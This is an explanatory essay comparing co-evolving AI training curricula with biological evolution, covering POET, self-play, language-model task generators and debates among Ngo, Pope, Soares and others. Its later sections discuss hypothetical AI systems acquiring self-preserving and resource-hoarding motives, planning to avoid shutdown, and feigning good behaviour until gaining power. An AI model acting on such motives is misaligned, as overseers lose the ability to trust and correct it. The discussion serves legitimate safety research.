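# Where co-evolving curricula differ from biological evolution

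## What co-evolving curricula are and what evolution is taken to predict

A co-evolving curriculum is a method of training an AI system in which the training tasks arise during training and change as the system improves. In ordinary machine learning, researchers fix the tasks beforehand, such as classifying a set of labelled photographs or playing one video game. In a co-evolving curriculum, either a second program produces new tasks to suit the system's current ability, or several systems train together and each one's progress makes the tasks harder for the others. Researchers have used versions of the idea since at least the 1990s, when they trained backgammon programs this way, and now apply it to large language models.

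People who build such systems often explain them by comparing them to biological evolution. Organisms also kept facing new problems, many of them created by other organisms, and after some four billion years the results include humans. If the comparison holds, the history of life is evidence about what this kind of training will produce, including things not yet seen in any training run.

### Natural selection, co-evolution and arms races

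Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable variants leave different numbers of descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Charles Darwin's example of wolves that differ in leg length. The long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs. Their cubs tend to have long legs too, and over enough generations long legs become common in the population. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect. Many rounds of the process, each building on the last, can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

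Darwin compared natural selection to the work of breeders, who choose which of their dogs or pigeons will mate. But a breeder has a trait in mind, whereas in the wild nobody chooses, and selection is only the difference in how many cubs each wolf leaves. Selection can also keep a population from changing, by removing variants that depart from a form that already does well.

Co-evolution occurs when two or more lineages (lines of descent that adapt separately) are each part of the environment that selects the others. In western North America, rough-skinned newts carry a nerve poison, tetrodotoxin, in their skin. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* reports that some newts hold up to 14 milligrams of it, which is enough to kill ten to twenty people. Some garter snakes can eat these newts whole and recover because their muscles have altered sodium channels that the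 poison cannot easily block, though this protection also makes the snakes slower. More poisonous newts favour more resistant snakes, which in turn favour still more poisonous newts. Biologists call this kind of escalation an arms race.

Even in this textbook case, the snakes may be adapting to the newts more than the newts are adapting to the snakes. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine sites in Washington and Oregon, and timed snakes on a four-metre track before and after a dose of the newts' poison. Resistance and toxicity roughly matched from site to site. The snakes' ancestry could not explain the variation in their resistance, which suggests that they had adapted to the local newts. But the genetic structure of the newt populations predicted their toxicity better than local conditions or snake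 resistance did.

Microbiologists see both escalating and non-escalating co-evolution in bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. In an arms race, as *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes it, each new defence or weapon builds on earlier ones, so bacteria can resist a growing range of phages and phages can infect a growing range of bacteria. In fluctuating selection, or Red Queen dynamics, a type does well while it is rare and badly once its enemies have adapted to it, so the population can change constantly without building on earlier changes.

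### The training loop

The artificial counterpart is a loop with at least two moving parts. One is the learner, the agent or model in training. The other is the source of its tasks. Where a separate program fills that role it is a task generator, though particular papers call it a proposer, a teacher or an adversary. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The generator proposes a task: a maze, an obstacle course, a mathematics problem, a broken program to repair.
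2. A verifier, meaning the program or rule that decides whether a task is valid and whether an answer to it is right, checks the proposal. For a programming task it might run a known solution and confirm that the solution passes the tests.
3. The learner attempts the task, often several times, since its behaviour is partly random.
4. The verifier scores the attempts. From those scores the training system also works out a score for the task, for example an estimate of how much the learner could still gain from it.
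5. Both sides change. A training algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters so that whatever it did in the better attempts becomes more likely. The generator may undergo training of the same sort, or the system may simply keep the high-scoring tasks and edit them.
6. The loop starts again with a somewhat better learner and different tasks.

Real systems drop or merge steps, but they change the tasks for much the same reason. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most of these systems, improves a model by using the difference between its better and worse attempts. When the model solves a task every time, or never, there may be no difference to use. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of training environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with fixed datasets, where material far beyond the model makes training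 unstable and material it has mastered stops improving it.

### Rivals and designed generators

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that the training system itself produces as learners and their tasks or rivals adapt to one another. The term now covers two rather different arrangements.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduced the term "autocurriculum" for learners who are each other's challenge. In self-play, a program trains against copies or past versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of suitable strength. In many-agent worlds, a whole population competes and cooperates. A well-known case is AlphaStar, a program that plays a real-time strategy game. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, describe how its main players trained against "exploiters" that looked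 for their weaknesses, and against past versions, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned earlier. Nobody writes tasks in such a system because the opponents serve as the tasks.

In the other arrangement, somebody designs a generator to make tasks. *POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019) generates obstacle courses, starting with flat ground and an untrained two-legged walker. It copies courses whose walkers do well enough and changes each copy slightly. It then discards the copies that are too easy or too hard and favours those least like earlier courses. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent course's walker. *POET* also periodically tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker with any that does better.

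Swapping walkers between courses helped. On flat ground, one walker had settled into moving forward without fully standing up. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to learn to stand and jump, and at iteration 1,175 the program moved that upright walker back to the flat ground. By iteration 2,300 it scored 349 there, against 309 for a run without swaps. Wang and colleagues also tried the obvious method of raising the difficulty step by step towards POET's hardest courses, but none of those attempts came close to reaching them.

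Later generators often choose tasks by regret, the best return achievable on a task minus the return the learner currently gets. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) develops this approach under the name unsupervised environment design. In the newest variant, language models write problems for other models or for themselves. Zong and colleagues class this variant with adaptive environments rather than self-play, because the writer is not a peer competing or collaborating with the solver within the same task.

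Which arrangement is closer to biology depends on the feature being compared. Rival learners are closer in the source of the pressure on them. Garter snakes must cope with toxic newts that are under pressures of their own, and no one sets the newts' toxicity at a level from which snakes can learn. One many-agent method, the Malthusian reinforcement learning described by Leibo and colleagues, also approximates the link between success and number of descendants in natural selection. Subpopulations grow in proportion to their success, and where resources are limited, the crowding puts new pressure on them. Most self-play lacks this link. In chess, for example, an algorithm shifts the program's parameters towards winning instead of giving winners more descendants, and the rules of the game stay fixed.

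POET resembles biological descent more closely than most self-play does. It has a population, copying with small changes, inheritance from parent to child, and lineages that branch. It also changes the terrain its walkers live on. But an obstacle course gains nothing by defeating a walker, and people decided what would count as too easy or too hard, so POET is closer to selective breeding than to evolution in the wild. Many-agent worlds better fit what biologists mean by co-evolution. For either kind of system, a lesson from evolution applies only if the training loop shares the feature of evolution that the lesson depends on.

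### Language-model agents in 2026

The early learners were mostly game players and simulated bodies. Many recent ones are language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating software. Zong and colleagues' August 2026 survey covers dozens of such systems. For instance, Socratic-SWE turns records of a model's own software work into new repair tasks, and RLAnything changes the tasks, the learner and the reward together across computer use, games and coding.

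In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained agents that type commands at a computer terminal. They started with 47,678 existing training environments and kept 127, discarding those that failed tests of quality or solvability or were too easy for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. They added newly written environments to bring the total to 500, then had a group of cooperating programs make each one harder over successive generations by lengthening the task or substituting a less familiar situation or a rarer skill. Verifiers confirmed that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. A scheduler moved the learner to the next environment once the learner had succeeded in more than six of eight attempts. After 200 training steps, two versions of the open model Qwen3.6 had gained 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points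 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test not used in training.

Strictly speaking, this is only half a co-evolving curriculum, because the programs that make the tasks harder don't receive any information about the learner's attempts. Only the schedule responds to them. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage, reporting that their environments kept giving the learner something to learn for longer than environments built around its failures. This is one team's comparison on two models, but if it holds up, mutual adaptation matters less to this kind of training than the analogy with biological evolution would suggest.

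### Four predictions

People draw four predictions about such training from the history of life: (1) novelty will continue without end; (2) general capability will emerge; (3) learners will acquire self-preserving and acquisitive motives; and (4) learners' goals will differ from the criterion used to select them. The first two are mostly hopes of researchers who want to build these systems, while the last two appear more often in writing about AI risk. Any of the four could be true while the others are false.

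The case for endless novelty rests on one example, biological evolution. Wang and colleagues call evolution open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and learnable things without settling, and they observe that a single run of it created every form of life and is still going. They write that no evolutionary algorithm comes near this, and that POET itself would need a richer way of describing its courses before it could run indefinitely. Biological co-evolution can also stop. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that in early laboratory studies of bacteria and phages, it stopped after half to one and a half cycles, when the bacteria reached a form of resistance that the phages could not evolve to overcome. Artificial learners can stall by going in circles, too. Leibo and colleagues point out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors,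 rivals may repeat the same few challenges forever.

The definition's requirement that tasks be learnable is hard to meet. When Fan and colleagues allowed large edits for up to fifteen generations, strong models' success rate on the resulting tasks fell to zero. The tasks were new and each had a working solution, but a learner that always fails gets no signal from them. With the smallest edits, the tasks stayed solvable, though successive changes sometimes partly undid one another.

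The argument for general capability is shorter. Wang and colleagues note that evolution is the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and Jiang calls autocurricula "promising paths" towards systems that approach general intelligence. A single success shows that a process of this broad kind can produce such intelligence, but it is little evidence of how often it would or what resources it would need, and a great many lineages went through the same process without reaching that level. Leibo and colleagues recognise that autocurricula should affect other animals as strongly as humans, so they add a further ingredient, our exceptionally long cultural memory, to explain the difference.

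The prediction about motives is based on how natural selection shaped animals. Animals that did not avoid predators or look for food left few descendants, so nearly every animal alive does both. By the same reasoning, agents that compete for scarce resources during training would come to protect themselves and accumulate things, and would keep doing so when people gave them other work. This argument has some force for a many-agent world in which agents compete for food and a dead agent collects no more reward, but much less for a model that writes and solves algebra problems, where there is nothing to hoard and the model tries again after a failed attempt.

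Humans are the usual example for the claim that goals will differ from the criterion for selection. Selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, but people pursue food, shelter, mates and much else, and many use contraception. In ancestral conditions, these wants led to descendants reliably enough that there was little selection pressure to replace them with a desire for descendants as such. The corresponding worry in AI is that a learner will acquire a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training but to different behaviour elsewhere. A learner rewarded for solving tasks could come to pursue something that merely accompanied success, and its scores would look the same until conditions changed. This could happen without a drive to survive, and the proxy goal could be power or something as harmless as a preference for the right-hand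 side of a maze.

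## The case that evolution is a good guide

The best-developed argument for taking the comparison seriously comes from Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, and it begins with a one-player game. The player lays black stones on a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones. Anyone who plays by trial and error will eventually find this, and will then have nothing left to learn from the game. If a second player lays a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way of the black ones, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

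Leibo and colleagues thought that much AI research was stuck in the solitaire version. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By that definition, the environments a learner practises in limit how intelligent it can become, and only more varied and complex environments can raise that limit. At the time, researchers were building these environments by hand. They made simulated three-dimensional worlds with mazes to navigate, rough terrain to forage over, and memory tests from psychology. Agents became proficient at many of these, but each new world took about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call the difficulty of producing enough interesting environments the "problem problem".

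Intelligence arose even though nobody built environments for living things. Leibo and colleagues propose that this happened because any species' innovation changes the environment to which other species must adapt. Early photosynthesisers were the main source of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which made possible all the later organisms that depend on it for energy. Leibo and colleagues think human culture works similarly, with each new institution giving people new rules to adapt to.

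To apply this to software, they use the term "adaptive unit" for anything that adapts, whether it is a species changing genetically, a program learning by reinforcement or a society changing its customs. They say many of the same principles apply whether evolution or learning does the adapting. That is a reasonable working assumption, but if genetic evolution and machine learning differ in some way that matters here, using the same term for species and programs will make the difference harder to notice.

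### Exploration by exploitation

Natural selection and reinforcement learning are both good at refining behaviour that already exists. But some version of a behaviour has to turn up by chance before either can refine it, and the more complex the behaviour, the less likely that is. It is even less likely if two agents have to stumble on the behaviour together.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually make a learner explore by having it sometimes try actions other than the one it currently rates highest. It loses some reward this way but may learn something. Leibo and colleagues argue that learners who affect one another can explore without giving up reward. Each learner keeps doing whatever it estimates will work best. As the others adapt, its old behaviour becomes less effective, which leads it to try something new. They call this exploration by exploitation. A predator is in this position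 when its prey evolves a countermeasure. So is an animal that drifts to an uninhabited island, where foraging methods that failed on the crowded mainland begin to work.

With two players, one player's change of strategy can give the other something to learn. Suppose that every option open to player B leads to the same outcome, so B has nothing to learn. Then player A changes strategy, and B's options begin to lead to different outcomes. B must now discover which strategy best answers A's and how to carry it out as a sequence of elementary movements. Once B has done so, A's new strategy may no longer be the best one, and A has something to learn. Leibo and colleagues claim that such a series of strategy changes can free a learner that would otherwise have stayed indefinitely at a local optimum, a behaviour that any small change would make worse.

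Their clearest evidence comes from board games. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered several joseki, patterns of play that human experts already knew, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variants. Its successor AlphaZero did something similar in chess. By the end of training, it no longer played the openings it had used most often partway through. This looks like a learner abandoning good solutions because its opponent had learned to counter them. But Leibo and colleagues expect a contest with few possible strategies to settle at an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and other contests cycle through the same strategies. Go and chess therefore show that a very large space of strategies can keep the process going for a long time.

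Cooperation can produce new problems too. If several herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, but together they ruin it, and one herder's restraint can't save it. The group can punish overgrazing, but each member would prefer to leave the effort of punishing to the others. The group then needs a way to deal with members who don't punish. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one such dilemma always creates another, and that the sequence may grow steadily in scope and complexity. They cite a simulation in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource. This shows one step in the sequence. They list as an open question whether anyone can state the general claim formally or test it by experiment.

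They also ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." They suggest that cultural memory made the difference for humans, and propose two feedback loops. In the first, a larger population competes harder and innovates more, useful innovations spread and support a still larger population, and a craft can survive the death of one master artisan. In the second, groups punish aggressive members, sometimes by killing them. Over generations people become more tolerant, which helps language develop, and language makes it easier to agree on whom to punish. They also leave open how to set up either loop in software.

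A developer can start a new network from an old one's parameters, so it begins with everything the old one learned, whereas an animal's offspring inherit almost nothing of what their parents learned. This advantage may give artificial learners some of the memory that other apes lacked, though later training can still overwrite what the old network learned.

### The existence proof

Researchers who study open-endedness start from the fact that evolution is a single long run that hasn't ended. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast this with a typical machine-learning run, which stops when it has solved its problem or got stuck. The evolutionary programs written by 2017 also soon stopped finding new things.

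Stanley and colleagues think these programs lacked a supply of new problems. Trees were a solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, but they also created a new problem, how to reach food high above the ground, and giraffes evolved to solve it. In contrast, Stanley and Lehman's method, novelty search, only looks for new solutions, by keeping the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. In one experiment it produced better walking gaits, on average, than a program that bred the best walkers, but the number of interesting ways to walk is limited.

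The program POET was an attempt to generate both obstacle courses and walkers that could solve them. Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. They used POET's optimisation method and gave each course five runs of up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while success required 230. Because a fall carried a 100-point penalty, the walkers had learned to go as far as a difficult obstacle and stand still. POET's walkers had reached the same courses through other, easier ones, in a sequence nobody had planned.

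This is good evidence that a hard problem can require stepping stones and that a program that generates many problems at once can find them. The comparison somewhat favours POET, because Wang and colleagues tested the new walkers on courses that POET had already solved. It also doesn't show whether the process could continue indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues disagree with part of Leibo and colleagues' argument, because they think rivals are not enough if the task stays the same. They write that however long two programs co-evolve at Go, the result will not be a general intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics. That would require changes to the environment and eventually to the reward. Leibo and colleagues' two examples differ in this respect. A new move in Go changes the position on the board, but oxygen changed what kinds of organism were possible. The case for evolution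 as a guide to general capability therefore depends much more on examples like oxygen than on Go.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, draws the most ambitious conclusion. He describes the usual approach to general AI as manual, because researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone must eventually fit them all together. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and says the list is far from complete. He proposes instead an "AI-generating algorithm" that would automatically learn the structure of the network, the method by which it learns, and the environments it learns in. One of his reasons is the history of the field. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent years hand-designing the features a program should detect, but from about 2012, programs that learned their own features did better.

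Clune's other reason is evolution, which he treats as an existence proof. He calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work", because Darwinian evolution, which he describes as a very unintelligent algorithm, went from the simplest replicators to the human mind under the right conditions.

Clune admits that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that nobody yet knows which parts of evolution an algorithm could leave out to run on the computers of the coming years. He also hopes that building such algorithms will reveal how likely intelligence is to emerge under suitable conditions, and how often general intelligence follows narrow intelligence. Life on Earth can't easily settle these questions, partly because we could only have arisen on a planet where intelligence did emerge. Clune thought his approach more likely than the manual one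 to produce general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain.

Stanley and colleagues give a reason to think that much of nature could be left out. A process can be simpler than its products, they argue, so it may be easier to write a program that evolves brains than to design a brain. And just as birds are not the only things that fly, life on Earth may not be the only possible open-ended process. They set out four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014:

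- An individual must meet some nontrivial minimum standard before it can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- Their potential size and complexity must have no upper limit.

The list leaves out much of biology, including DNA, sex and predators. But it is a hypothesis, and Stanley had loosened the third condition by 2017. It was also unclear how to recognise success. An artificial world called Geb passed the strictest statistical test of open-endedness then in use, but Stanley and colleagues say that observers of worlds like it saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest.

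Language models have since made it much easier to produce new problems. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), two models start as copies of the same pretrained model, and one poses problems for the other to solve. *SPADE* (2026) describes how language models can also write whole environments as code, so a generator no longer has to choose from a short list of stump heights and gap widths. According to *SPADE*, however, self-play at the scale of language models is often unstable.

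Plentiful problems are also not quite what Stanley and colleagues were asking for. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that an open-ended curriculum must not only set harder tasks but also lead learners to discover skills they can reuse and combine in other families of tasks. Without pressure to keep the set of basic skills small, learners may pile up fragile behaviours and tricks that work on only one task. Many methods also still depend on answers that a program can check, and *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes moving beyond such tasks as future work.

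### What competition rewards

If evolution is a guide to what learners trained this way will be able to do, it may also be a guide to what they will want. Stanley and colleagues found this hopeful. They observe that nobody knows how to write down human values mathematically, but that open-ended evolution produced those values once. Creating an artificial world where gentle cooperation flourishes, they suggest, might be easier than writing the values down. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, explores similar ideas in his essay series *Shaping safer goals*, but he is more worried about what competition would produce.

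Ngo predicts that when many agents train together, the reward function will not directly reward their most intelligent behaviour. Suppose agents compete for virtual food and are rewarded only for gathering it. To gather more, they might work out the physics of their simulated world, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions. Researchers would care far more about those skills than about the food. But the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, so Ngo expects researchers to pick rewards that matter little in themselves, mainly to make agents compete and cooperate. Knowing the reward would then tell us little about what the agents had come to want.

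Most of the pressure on each agent would instead come from the other agents. An agent benefits from having allies when its rivals have them, and from accumulating resources when others might take what is left. Changing the task may not help much. An agent that builds towers and an agent that takes them down can both use levers, pulleys and helpers, so training on both tasks could still produce an interest in all three. A varied enough set of tasks might penalise every unwanted motive, but somebody would first have to know which motives to look for.

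Ngo compares this kind of training to human history. Over a very long period, evolution gave our ancestors general abilities, such as abstraction and an understanding of other minds, along with a set of basic motives. Building on these, a modern person needs only a few years of learning to do a job that no ancestor ever did. An AI system might likewise train for a long time in a competitive world and then briefly for a particular job, a step called fine-tuning.

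Ngo's example is an agent that learned to amass resources because doing so was reliably rewarded, and is then fine-tuned to run a company without enriching itself. The fine-tuning might remove the desire for resources, or the agent might keep the desire and conclude that the best way to satisfy it is to behave well until it has more power. Either way, the agent would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes just one extra inference, whereas the first requires undoing something that training has reinforced for a very long time. His guess about how training works is plausible, but he doesn't support it with an experiment.

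Ngo also ranks four kinds of training: answering questions, playing games and other limited tasks, doing general tasks in a large simulated world, and competing against many other agents. He argues that each is more dangerous than the one before it but makes general intelligence easier to reach. If so, the training most like evolution would be the most tempting for developers and the most dangerous. Ngo says he doesn't fully defend this ranking, and the success of language models counts against part of it, since they became highly capable without starting in a competitive world. As he points out, developers usually train them on text first and add reinforcement learning later.

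### Which motives form first

A later development of Ngo's argument draws more heavily on natural history. It also predicts that motives to survive and acquire things form first, then flexible learning and planning, and most social motives last. An animal that knew its predators' scent, understood how their muscles work and could calculate exactly where they would land when they pounced, but had no inclination to act on any of this, would soon die. A much simpler animal that moved away from the scent would do better. Selection should therefore favour crude attractions and aversions long before it favours an understanding of the world.

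Social motives would come later because many of them are useful only to an animal that can already adjust its behaviour as circumstances change. Ants and bees are possible counterexamples, since their colonies cooperate in elaborate ways although each insect has little flexibility.

Agents that compete for resources during training might develop in the same order. If planning develops on top of existing desires, much else in the network may come to depend on those desires, and removing them could damage the agent's abilities. But training might instead gradually compress older learning into something simple and separate, which would make it easier to find and edit. The first possibility seems somewhat more likely on this account, though the uncertainty is wide. It is also unclear whether early motives would feed into the agent's planning or remain separate reflexes, since animals seem to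 have both kinds. The difference matters because an agent that recoils from danger by reflex is much less of a threat than one that plans to avoid being switched off.

Timing also affects one of Ngo's proposed remedies. He suggests putting human instructions into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying them, and making those instructions often conflict with whatever else the agents want. But an agent that already wants to survive and acquire resources might learn that obedience helps it do both. Starting the instructions early in training, before such motives are well established, might help, but there may not be much time if survival motives form before almost everything else.

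Natural history also gives some grounds for optimism. In a model by the biologists Fletcher and Doebeli, altruism can spread when cooperative individuals meet one another more often than they would by chance. Humans bring this about by recognising relatives, remembering how people have behaved, gossiping and choosing their partners. Ngo infers that different conditions would have made us kinder. For example, cooperation would have been easier and more worthwhile if people could see each other's intentions directly. The domestication of dogs suggests something similar, since people bred wolves into animals that readily take on what humans want from them. Developers control far more about a simulated world than breeders control about dogs, so on this view evolution could help developers choose conditions that favour better motives.

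Ngo presents his examples about altruism as aids to intuition and doesn't think they offer a reliable way to build safe AI. In *Shaping safer goals* he calls all his proposed techniques "speculative brainstorming" and says he isn't confident in any of them as research directions. The account of which motives form first is also tentative, and includes the caveat that some adversarial training puts no pressure on a model to protect itself.

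### Which similarities matter

The most important similarity for capability is that solving one problem creates another. The supply of possible problems also can't run out. If Wang and colleagues are right, this requires a world that can change along with the learners. Some of the new problems must be within reach of the learners' current abilities, and the learners must keep enough of their earlier solutions to build on.

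Much else about evolution may be unnecessary. Neither genes nor death seems essential, and an algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters might replace differences in the number of offspring. But Clune's existence proof applies only to evolution as it actually happened, with all its organisms and billions of years, and nobody has the resources to run that process. Each part that researchers leave out weakens the evidence that the rest will work.

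The prediction about motives requires different similarities. Resources must be scarce enough that one agent's gain is often another's loss. Agents must also last long enough within a training episode to benefit from surviving and saving resources, and these benefits must be consistent enough for training to reinforce the same motives repeatedly. The agents don't have to reproduce, since ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to avoid dying if it stops earning reward when it dies. The process doesn't have to be open-ended either, because even a short arms race might produce a tendency to hoard.

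## The case that evolution is a weak guide

Any training loop differs from evolution in many ways, but most of them are irrelevant to a given prediction. A difference weakens an analogy only if the predicted outcome depends on the feature that differs.

One prediction based on human evolution is that AI systems will at some point become far more capable very quickly, as humans did. A developer may deliberately build an agent that learns fast, whereas nobody intended brains to become good at learning. This difference doesn't weaken the prediction, because a fast learner makes fast progress either way. But an animal's death erases nearly everything it learned, whereas a network in training keeps its parameters from one task to the next. This second difference does weaken the prediction if human progress became sudden because our ancestors found a way around that loss.

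The same test applies to predictions about motives. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that market competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that the market weeds out unsuccessful systems, but objects that Lewontin's three conditions are only the minimum that natural selection requires. Processes that meet them can still differ in other ways, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents or how much a small genetic change affects fitness. If selfishness depends on features like these, showing that a training process meets the three conditions isn't enough to predict that it will produce selfish systems.

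### Why human progress accelerated

The AI researcher Nate Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. In his analogy, evolution slowly produced human minds, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have added them. Training might likewise produce something inside a network that improves much faster than training could improve it.

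Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humanity's rise had causes specific to evolution. In most species, each generation learns over billions of small steps and then dies. Almost none of that learning reaches the next generation, which inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Human culture lets each generation pass on part of what it has learned.

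Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genetic evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster. This assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of genetic change, which Pope thinks is likely. The 100,000 figure is a guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance a hundred times faster than genes.

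On this account, human brains had been improving gradually, and the improvement mattered much more once learning could accumulate. Pope sees no comparable waste of learning in AI development, because developers put most of their computation into one large training run instead of spreading it across millions of short-lived learners.

One difficulty for Pope's explanation is that many other animals also teach or imitate one another, yet none took off as humans did. The explanation therefore works only if human culture could keep growing, while other animals' traditions gave each generation only a roughly fixed head start. It is unclear what made human culture different. If it was a single discovery, such as a language flexible enough to describe almost anything, AI systems might make a similar discovery, and that could be sudden too.

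Pope compares evolution to a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from its accidents, even though they also want to build cars that don't explode. He later put the point in terms of probability, in a reply to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Suppose someone wonders whether there is a general tendency for learning processes to produce sudden jumps. By Bayes' rule, the sudden human rise should change their odds as follows:

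odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the human rise if the tendency exists ÷ probability of the human rise if it doesn't)

Soares's argument requires the human rise to be very likely with the tendency and very unlikely without it, so that the ratio of the two probabilities is large. Pope thinks the rise was almost certain either way, because so much learning was going to waste. The ratio would then be about one, and the rise wouldn't change the odds that the tendency exists.

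Mowshowitz agrees that we could learn nothing from the human case if it was bound to happen anyway. But he thinks most people wouldn't find Pope's mechanism obvious if they hadn't already seen the result. He imagines a world where civilisation developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He says people there would be crazy to expect the same of AI as we do. Pope answers that such a world would contradict almost everything he believes about how learning processes gain abilities.

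Pope's conclusion that the odds shouldn't move at all holds only if we are nearly certain that his explanation is right. Suppose someone gives it a 50% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the human rise would have been very unlikely without a general tendency. For that person, human history is weak evidence for the tendency, about doubling its odds.

### Agents that learn at run time

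Pope lists three things that an AI developer would have to do to repeat the human case:

1. Create an inner learner whose own learning signal makes no mention of human goals.
2. Give that inner learner about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process that created it.
3. Let it run without supervision or intervention from the outer process.

Most co-evolving curricula differ sharply from biological evolution because their learners, such as AlphaZero and POET's walkers, carry what they have learned from one task to the next.

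A curriculum that trains agents to learn at run time comes closer to biological evolution. Such an agent might get several attempts at an unfamiliar game. Its parameters stay fixed while it plays, but it keeps a record of what it has tried and can use that to do better on the next attempt. After the game, training adjusts the parameters so that the agent will make better use of its experience in future games, and the record is deleted. Learning therefore happens at two levels, quickly within each game and slowly through training, and the agent loses at least some of what it learned when each game ends. Clune's proposal to have an algorithm discover the learning method itself also has these two levels.

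The second condition is much harder to meet. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known method for training networks to adapt quickly, which used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. A language-model agent can now produce many thousands of words of reasoning and commands before a parameter update, so the ratio can be much larger than 40, but a single attempt is still far short of a billion steps.

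Reinforcement learning also differs from biological evolution in that it stores part of what an agent discovered in the agent's parameters, even if the developer deletes its notes. A sudden improvement could still occur if a curriculum had wiped its agents' memories after every task and the developer then let them keep and share what they wrote. Its size would depend on how much useful learning had not been stored in the parameters.

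Self-generated curricula most resemble the human case in how they are supervised. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who replaces evolution with an imagined designer called Ev. Ev sets up humanity's initial conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. In this version, the danger comes from how long a learner runs unsupervised, and it doesn't matter much whether generations die. People who write training tasks at least know what they are asking the system to practise, but when a generator writes the tasks and a program checks the answers, a learner can practise for a long time on things nobody has looked at. The training algorithm intervenes constantly, but only to raise the program's scores.

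Pope himself thinks that AI systems refining training data could lead to very rapid progress. He considers this riskier than having them research better algorithms, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, and feedback loops could move those values away from ones humans can accept. He thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He also doubts that a model can get far in a new field without gathering new data from it. But he says that the long-term effects of training models on the outputs of earlier models are less predictable, and a curriculum in which a language model writes its own problems does something close to this at every step. So Pope's argument removes the human precedent as a reason to expect trouble from such training, but the risk from feedback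 loops remains, and it does not depend on any comparison with evolution.

### Learning without new data

Byrnes raised a related objection in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero also kept improving without new outside data. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that language models had no comparable ability, but he expected someone to add it eventually. He doubted Pope's claim that any rapid progress would be less abrupt and less general than it was in humans. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work at all, and it became superhuman within days.

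Pope answered that a system can teach itself only if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. In his later reply to Mowshowitz, he described a model that trains repeatedly on those of its own answers that a judge, which could be a person, a program or another model, has scored well. In most fields, the judge's scores eventually stop tracking real quality, and further rounds bring no benefit. Chess is an extreme exception because the rules always determine who won, and mathematical proof is another because a program can check each step. Pope says the world would look extremely different if we could tell as easily and reliably which of two scientific theories or engineering designs was better.

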